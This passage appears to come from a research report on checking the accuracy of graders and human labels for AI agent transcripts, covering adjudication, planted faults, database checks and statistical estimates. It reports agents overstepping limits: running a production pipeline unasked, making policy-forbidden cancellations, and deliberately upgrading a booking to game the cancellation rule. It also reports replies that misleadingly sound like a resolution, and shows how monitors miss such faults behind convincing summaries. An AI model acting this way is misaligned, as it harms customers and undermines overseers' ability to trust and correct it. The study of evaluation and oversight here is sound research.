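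Huang and colleagues audited their own grader in this way on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts. The grader agreed with 159 of 188 labels, or 84.6%. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the reviewers found that the abstract didn't support the label. Experts looked at the other 17 without knowing which explanation came from the grader. They favoured the label in 6 and the grader in 4, and could not settle 7. The researchers assumed that the grader was right in about 7 of the 17, the same proportion as in the 10 settled cases. They added these 7 and the earlier 12 to the 159 agreements, and so estimated the grader's accuracy at 178 of 188, or 94.7%.

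The disagreements included some clear label errors. In one, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled true. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a possible increase in risk for a rare one. A grader that overlooked the rare variant would have agreed with the label, and nobody would have checked it.

The estimate of 94.7% is also generous because it credits the grader in disputes where the abstract didn't support the label, even though the opposite verdict isn't necessarily right. Crediting the grader only with the 4 disputes that experts decided in its favour would put its accuracy at 86.7%. Both figures count all 159 agreements as correct, so every two cases in which the grader and the label were both wrong would lower either figure by about one percentage point.

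Medical studies have used the same shortcut. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, if the algorithm and a human reader gave an unadjudicated image the same rating, that rating became the reference label, so any mistake they shared counted as a correct answer for both. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated only the 62 results on which a new test for infections differed from established methods, and reported that agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated discrepancies but left the original performance figures unchanged, so readers can see what the investigation found without mistaking a one-sided correction for a better estimate.

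Such an audit can also favour one grader over another. If experts review only the labels that grader A disputes, they will correct errors that A detected but miss those that only grader B detected. Two versions of DeepFact-Eval, the grader that Huang and colleagues built, challenged labels in the second and third rounds. They later scored 83.4% and 87.2% on the finished benchmark, while the best rival, which had made no challenges, scored 69.1%. DeepFact-Eval also led on the known-answer claims, whose answers didn't depend on the challenges, so it is probably the better grader. But the benchmark may exaggerate its lead.

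### Checking the agreements too

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) also reviewed a few of the items on which the graders had matched the labels. They compared JEV, a cheap grader that returns a verdict and probabilities without explanation, with GPT-6 on 990 items from three benchmarks. Graders choose the better of two answers in RewardBench and JudgeBench, while in HaluEval they judge whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

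A member of the research team judged every item on which at least one of the two graders contradicted the label, and 20 control items on which both matched it. This person could not see the labels, the graders' verdicts or which items were controls. The table combines the results from the three benchmarks.

| Graders matching the label | Items judged | Result of adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 108 | 82 for GPT-6, 8 for JEV, 18 undecided |
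| Neither | 55 | 30 for the graders, 9 for the label, 16 undecided |
| Both | 20 | 18 for the label, 2 undecided |

Many of the labels that both graders contradicted were wrong. On HaluEval, the adjudicators sided with the graders on 24 of 26 such items. After all the label corrections on that benchmark, JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, so JEV went from slightly ahead of GPT-6 to 2.5 points behind.

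On JudgeBench, by contrast, bad labels did not cause JEV's poor results. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14.6 points on the original labels, and the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputes and with JEV on one. Most items on which neither grader matched the label remained undecided, often because both answers were acceptable.

Only the audit's control items could have exposed a mistake shared by the label and both graders. None of the 20 control labels turned out to be clearly wrong, but 20 items are too few to rule out a serious problem. If 14% of labels like these were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Both graders matched the label on 827 of the 990 items, so up to about 115 wrong labels could have gone unnoticed. Showing with similar confidence that the error rate was below 1% would require about 300 controls without an error.

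The adjudication also had weaknesses. Li and colleagues had planned for two people to judge every item, but an AI model replaced the second person. One of the paper's authors settled any disagreement between the model and the human adjudicator, but labels they agreed on stood, so a mistake they shared would have survived. The two agreed well on HaluEval (kappa 0.81) but poorly on RewardBench (kappa 0.29), where the judgement was often a matter of preference. The corrected labels are therefore more convincing for HaluEval than for RewardBench.

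### Disputes about how strict to be

Adjudicators can also disagree about how strictly to apply a standard. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts with fact-checking experience decide whether claims in AI-written answers about political news were true or false. The experts were to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Even so, their agreement on about 300 test claims was only moderate (alpha = 0.39).

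The experts' written reasons showed that most disagreements were about strictness rather than the facts. For example, they could accept the same evidence about countries' views of the UN Security Council and still disagree about whether it justified the phrase "most states". More senior experts settled the disputed labels and gave further guidance on ambiguous claims.

The grader agreed only moderately with the resulting labels and tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that in 60% of them the grader was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the grader's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including those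 that already matched the experts' labels. These percentages imply that about 62% of the "false" verdicts matched the original labels.

The higher figure partly reflects a change of standard. Under the written instructions, an ambiguous claim should be marked true, so a grader that calls it false has made an error, even if the verdict is defensible. The 60% combines these cases with real mistakes by the experts, and counting the two separately would be more informative. The review was also one-sided, since it didn't cover false claims that both the experts and the grader had accepted.

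### Who may adjudicate

An adjudicator has to know the subject well enough to judge the evidence. In a pilot study for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that someone who worked on training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate when checking a report on a neighbouring topic, how models retrieve documents. Annotators outside their own specialism also tended to defer to whoever had labelled the claim first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

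The adjudicator should also be independent of both the grader and the original annotators. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a study of gum disease, two specialists labelled the cases separately and discussed those on which they differed. A third, more experienced specialist, who had not taken part in the first round and did not see the AI models' answers, decided the seven cases they could not settle. However, for data-protection reasons this specialist saw only case summaries, while the original two had seen full charts and X-rays. An adjudicator of agent transcripts needs to see at least as much of the record as the annotators did, or the final decision may rest on weaker evidence than the labels it replaces.

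Letting the most senior person decide is common but has little to do with evidence. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists all agreed on 53.5% of 792 skin lesions. The most experienced pathologist chose the label for the 72 lesions without a majority diagnosis. This rule is consistent, but the most experienced person can also be unsure. The senior lawyer who rejudged ten of her own document rulings for Grossman and Cormack repeated only five.

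Group discussions can also favour whoever is most senior or confident, so Duggan and colleagues hid the radiologists' names and had them write their comments. In one case, an outvoted radiologist measured the width of the heart relative to the chest and used the measurement to persuade the others that the heart was enlarged. Asking for such evidence gives a lone dissenter a fair chance. Researchers can likewise require people who label transcripts to cite the step on which each label depends.

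AI models can adjudicate too. Huang and colleagues had each of their three graders decide between its own verdicts and another grader's. In every pairing, the adjudicated verdicts were more accurate on the known-answer claims than the other grader's verdicts alone. Accuracy was about the same whether the stronger or the weaker grader adjudicated, which suggests that it was limited by the evidence the two had found rather than by the adjudicator's skill. However, all three graders used OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that an adjudicator of the same kind would miss. Huang and colleagues plan to use AI auditors for most future updates and to bring experts back once the changes exceed 5% of the labels.

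### What adjudication costs

Adjudicating disputes usually takes less time than producing the labels, because the adjudicator has fewer items to check and knows what to look for. DeepFact took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the original labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audit rounds took 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7%. The number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 361, then to 247 and 182.

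Researchers can save more effort by reviewing only some disputes. When Huang and colleagues replayed their records as if experts had audited a random 75% of disputes in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for a full audit. With 25% audited, it was 76.2%. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds of comments, so they rarely needed long discussions. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 of the photographs they used to develop their model, or about 0.2%, and used those to tune it.

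Checking a label the annotators agreed on takes longer than settling a disputed one, because nobody has pointed to a problem and the reader has to go through the whole transcript. Suppose two annotators each spend half an hour on each of 200 transcripts, about what the Who&When experts needed per run, for a total of 200 hours. If they disagree on 40 transcripts and an adjudicator needs 15 minutes for each, adjudication takes 10 hours. Having a new reader go through 60 of the agreed transcripts in full takes another 30 hours. If this reader were reliable and found no wrong labels, the researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed labels were wrong.

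## Reference answers that do not depend on reading the whole transcript

Adjudication can't catch a fault that every reader missed. Researchers can avoid this by planting the fault themselves, checking what the agent changed, or estimating error rates from how often several labellers agree. None of these methods requires anyone to read a whole transcript correctly, but each provides a reference for only part of what a grader is supposed to judge.

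### How to plant an error

Programmers have used planted errors since the 1970s. They insert known bugs into working code and count how many their tests detect. The equivalent for transcripts takes five steps:

1. Start with a run that is correct, and keep the original as a control.
2. Change one step, then replay the rest if possible. Mohammadi edited the agent's list of tool calls and ran the edited list in a fresh copy of the environment, so the later tool outputs were real.
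3. Have someone who knows where the fault is confirm that it breaks the criterion and that a reader could find it. This person only has to read the steps that bear on it.
4. Make a harmless edit to another copy.
5. Give each version to the grader separately, and to different annotators.

A planted error has to be discoverable from the material. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes an edit that changed a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in one part of a manuscript but left the original figure in the results. If the edit had changed the figure in both places, nobody could have found the error by reading.

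Harmless edits show whether a grader reacts to signs of editing instead of the fault. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses them as controls, alongside pairs of correct and faulty runs by an agent that works with medical records.

Editing a run can leave clues to the fault. In 75 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the agent refunded an order's full price but its reply still gave the authorised amount, so a grader could catch the fault by comparing the two numbers. But a real agent tested on the same tasks always reported the amount it had refunded.

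Researchers also need to plant a variety of faults. Mohammadi planted an invented promise in 50 replies but used only four different sentences. The grader that checked every step flagged one sentence in all 8 replies that contained it, but flagged the other three only once in 42 replies combined. Its overall detection rate of 18% therefore depended mostly on how often the first sentence appeared.

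### Apollo Research's planted failures

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used planted failures on a larger scale. Apollo had a language model insert failures into real coding sessions, which produced 2,904 transcripts. Each transcript was meant to show one of five problems: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions or broader security faults. A filter removed implausible edits, such as tool results with no matching tool call.

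Sixteen graders then scored each failure's severity from 1 to 10. They were told which kind of problem to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

Planting a failure in a transcript establishes that the failure is there, but not how serious it is. To set reference scores, Apollo Research passed each transcript through several models that had been told about the inserted failure, and refined this process until its staff agreed with 99 of 100 scores they checked by hand. The reference scores therefore still depend on AI judgement, and Apollo Research warns that the comparison is circular because a grader scores well by agreeing with those models.

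In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8, and the researchers considered a score of 7 or 8 justifiable. The graders' scores ranged from 2 to 7. The grader that gave a 2 correctly identified the violation but rated it as minor, so a low score doesn't mean that a grader missed the failure. For nearly every grader, unwanted deletions were easier to score than other failures, while ignored instructions were the hardest for most.

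### Detection by position and length

Researchers can test directly whether long transcripts are harder to judge by planting the same fault in short, medium and long versions of a run, padded with harmless steps. Placing the fault near the beginning, middle or end of each version gives nine combinations, and no annotator should see the same fault twice. Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 faults per combination, or 864 transcripts in all. At half an hour each, annotators would need 432 hours, plus time for the clean versions.

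Comparing runs that happen to be long or short takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models' accuracy at finding an agent's first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. In *StepShield* (2026), a grader's score for early detection of rogue behaviour fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. But longer runs may also involve harder tasks and contain more mistakes. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* marked an average of 7.6 errors per run in 50 failed runs, with only one critical error in each. Longer runs contained more errors, so a grader looking for the critical one has more wrong answers to choose from.

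*The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which used generated sessions of 2 to 64 turns with filler unrelated to the correct answer. Two of the seven graders were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict this drop. The average across graders declined smoothly, although no single grader's performance did. An automatic check also found two pieces of filler that accidentally contained values used in the test, so researchers should check filler as carefully as the planted fault.

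*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models were best at detecting errors near the end of financial documents and worst at detecting those in the middle. If transcript graders behave the same way, planting every fault near the end would make them look better than they are.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

*DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data-processing systems with faults from real incidents. The table shows how often agents built on three models correctly identified the root cause.

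| Model | Planted faults | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |

The three models ranked in the same order on the planted and natural faults, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The natural set also contained only ten incidents. The two sets had no fault families in common, and the two stronger models did much better on the natural faults.

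Mohammadi found a difference in the other direction. He had a language model run the customer-support agent 60 times. Automatic checks found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The grader that checked each step flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern he had not planted.

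Graders can therefore detect planted errors at a higher or lower rate than natural ones. Planted errors are better suited to comparing graders and exposing particular weaknesses. They don't show how often failures occur in real use, and they can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. A grader's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false claims, and most of DeepFact's known-answer claims were false.

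### Checking what the agent changed

Some failures are easier to find in a database than in a transcript. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline's tools carry out any properly formatted request, even if the policy forbids it. For one inexpensive agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message. A forbidden cancellation would look successful in the transcript, and a reader would have to compare it with the policy to notice the problem.

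Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four ways of judging such runs, using 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- A grader running on GPT-4.1 mini read the transcript and gave a pass or fail.
- The same grader read the transcript together with the company policy.
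- A simple rule checked whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent had made one. It failed any run where the two didn't match.

When the main grader judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. The grader was reliable, but its validity depended on whether its verdicts or the benchmark's were correct.

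### The human labels

To find out, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations on three questions, without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Was it right to change, or not change, the database? | 75.0% | 0.48 |

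Agreement on policy was low, so the two met once to clarify the criterion. They decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so a mistake the agent had corrected no longer counted. Both then relabelled that question independently. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.31.

The new criterion made both annotators more likely to answer "compliant", which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. It did little to help them agree on which conversations broke the policy.

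They still disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations, with 80 disputed labels in total. They settled these together by going back to the evidence, and wrote down a reason for each decision. They were allowed to leave a label unresolved but never did. During the meeting, they also added a rule that if a customer had fully confirmed a request and then left, the agent should still have carried it out. The rule affected seven conversations.

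The procedure was careful and Im published the original labels, but the adjudicators weren't independent. One had designed the study, and both worked at the same company. They also didn't review the 280 labels they had agreed on, so any mistakes they shared remained. Im repeated the analysis using only labels on which the two had agreed independently. The main conclusions held, but this check couldn't reveal shared mistakes either.

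### Forbidden database changes

According to the final labels, the agent changed the database in 11 conversations when it should not have. In one airline case, the policy didn't allow a customer to cancel a reservation, but the agent cancelled it anyway and the conversation ended politely. The main grader passed all 11. It had been given shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full ones and added stronger graders.

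| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy mostly made it stricter. It caught every forbidden change but also gave failing grades to 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had judged correct on all three questions.

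The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes by definition, because it fails every unexpected change and a conversation counted as one of the 11 only if the agent had made one. The middle column is a fairer test, because it covers all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but got the content or timing wrong.

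Applying the rule also requires knowing whether a change was expected, which the benchmark's answer key supplies. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request, but that may not be enough because whether an airline should cancel a booking can depend on when the customer made it and whether they bought insurance. Someone would have to check those facts for each case.

On policy compliance, none of the four main evaluators beat answering "compliant" every time. That answer matched the labels 69% of the time, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, compared with 60% to 67% for the evaluators. The differences are within sampling error, and the labels for this question were the least consistent.

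The evaluators also gave one overall verdict on each conversation rather than judging compliance separately, and Im compared that verdict with all three labels. If an agent followed the policy but failed to complete the task, an evaluator that correctly failed the conversation would count as wrong on compliance. The result shows that a general pass or fail is a poor measure of compliance, but a grader asked directly about compliance might do better.

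### Violations behind a correct end state

Even a perfect check of the final database misses violations that leave the database in the right state. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, so the agent cancels without checking the date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up correct, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

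To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues had a language model turn the written policy into code that looked up the facts needed to approve each change. They then searched the transcript to see whether the agent had already obtained those facts. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs in which the agent tried to change the database reached the correct end state despite a skipped check. Im cites these figures as shares of database changes, but they are shares of runs. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes and reports that, in successful runs, a standard agent made 25% of its airline changes and 48% of its retail changes without a required check.

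These automatic checks also need validation. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found that 7% of them reached the correct end state but skipped checks. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the same cases. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20% of runs, and most of its flags were false alarms.

An agent can also reach the expected result by breaking a rule on purpose. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The policy doesn't permit this, but tau2-bench gave the agent full credit because the task called for a cancellation. The agent would also pass under Im's rule, for the same reason. Judging compliance by the final state, as Im's annotators decided to do, makes such violations easy to overlook.

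### Graders that inspect the result

Graders with tools can check an agent's work themselves. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 transcripts from 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. Except for the web searches, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the grader open files, query databases or look at the screen. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77.

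The improvement is large, but the scores are still modest. If half the runs had succeeded, a grader that passed everything would get an F1 score of 67. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the transcripts alone, ahead of GPT-5 mini with tools, although Shi and colleagues write that their tool-using graders consistently beat the best graders without tools.

Most of the reference labels didn't depend on anyone reading the transcript. Scripts checked the files, databases and documents, and people then reviewed the results. For the office tasks, Shi and colleagues included long successful runs and short failed ones so that graders couldn't rely on length. The labels for 27 web-search transcripts are weaker because they came from a vote among six models, including versions of two that the researchers also tested as graders.

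Inspecting the final state doesn't show everything an agent did. If the agent read a confidential file, or deleted one and then restored it, the files may look untouched. Changing a step and rerunning it tests only what caused the outcome. A grader still needs the transcript to judge how the agent behaved along the way.

### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

Researchers can sometimes estimate labellers' error rates without knowing any correct answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a method for combining doctors' assessments of the same patients. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the one most labellers chose, and estimates how often each labeller disagrees with those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the labellers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

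A small example shows why this can work. Suppose annotators A and B and a grader each give a pass or fail. Their errors are independent, equally common on good and bad transcripts, and rarer than correct answers. For each pair, let m be twice their agreement rate minus one. The grader's accuracy is then

½ × (1 + √(m for A and grader × m for B and grader / m for A and B))

If A and B agree on 74% of transcripts, A and the grader on 86%, and B and the grader on 77%, the three values of m are 0.48, 0.72 and 0.54. The grader's accuracy is ½ × (1 + √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48)), or 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for A and 80% for B. If errors are independent, labellers agree more often than chance only because they tend to find the right answer, so the one who agrees most with the others is the most accurate.

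Now suppose that in one transcript in five, the agent breaks a rule but writes a convincing summary, and all three labellers trust the summary. They are all wrong on these transcripts and are as accurate as before on the rest.

| Labeller | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 92% | 72% |
| Annotator B | 84% | 64% |
| Grader | 96% | 76% |

Relying on the same summary lowers the labellers' true accuracy but raises their estimated accuracy, because the formula counts the extra agreement as evidence that they are right. Dawid and Skene's full method has the same weakness. It finds the two hidden groups of transcripts that best explain the labels, which researchers interpret as passes and fails. If all the labellers rely on the summary, the groups may instead be transcripts with good summaries and transcripts with bad ones.

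It may be impossible to tell from the labels that this has happened. Three labellers can give eight combinations of pass and fail, and the frequencies of those combinations provide seven independent numbers. The full method uses all seven to estimate seven unknowns: the share of bad transcripts and two error rates for each labeller. That leaves no data to test whether the labellers' errors are independent. Adding labellers makes a test possible, but the new labellers may take the same shortcut.

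Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests are enough to estimate their error rates if researchers use both on two groups of patients with different rates of disease. The equivalent here would be one annotator and one grader both labelling transcripts from two agents, one of which breaks rules more often. This assumes that the annotator and grader make errors independently, and that each has the same error rates for both agents. If one agent's violations are harder to spot, the estimates will be wrong.

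Adding more AI graders may not solve the problem. Apollo Research subtracted each grader's severity scores from the reference scores and found that the differences correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models. Errors in the reference would produce some correlation between any two graders, but the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Running one model repeatedly is no better. Mohammadi's majority vote of three runs of the same grader missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those, none of the runs had flagged the transcript.

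Planted errors can test the independence assumption, because they show how often an annotator and a grader miss the same errors. If that happens much more often than chance would predict, the estimates can't be trusted. A database check may be a better third labeller than another language model, because the agent's summary doesn't affect it.
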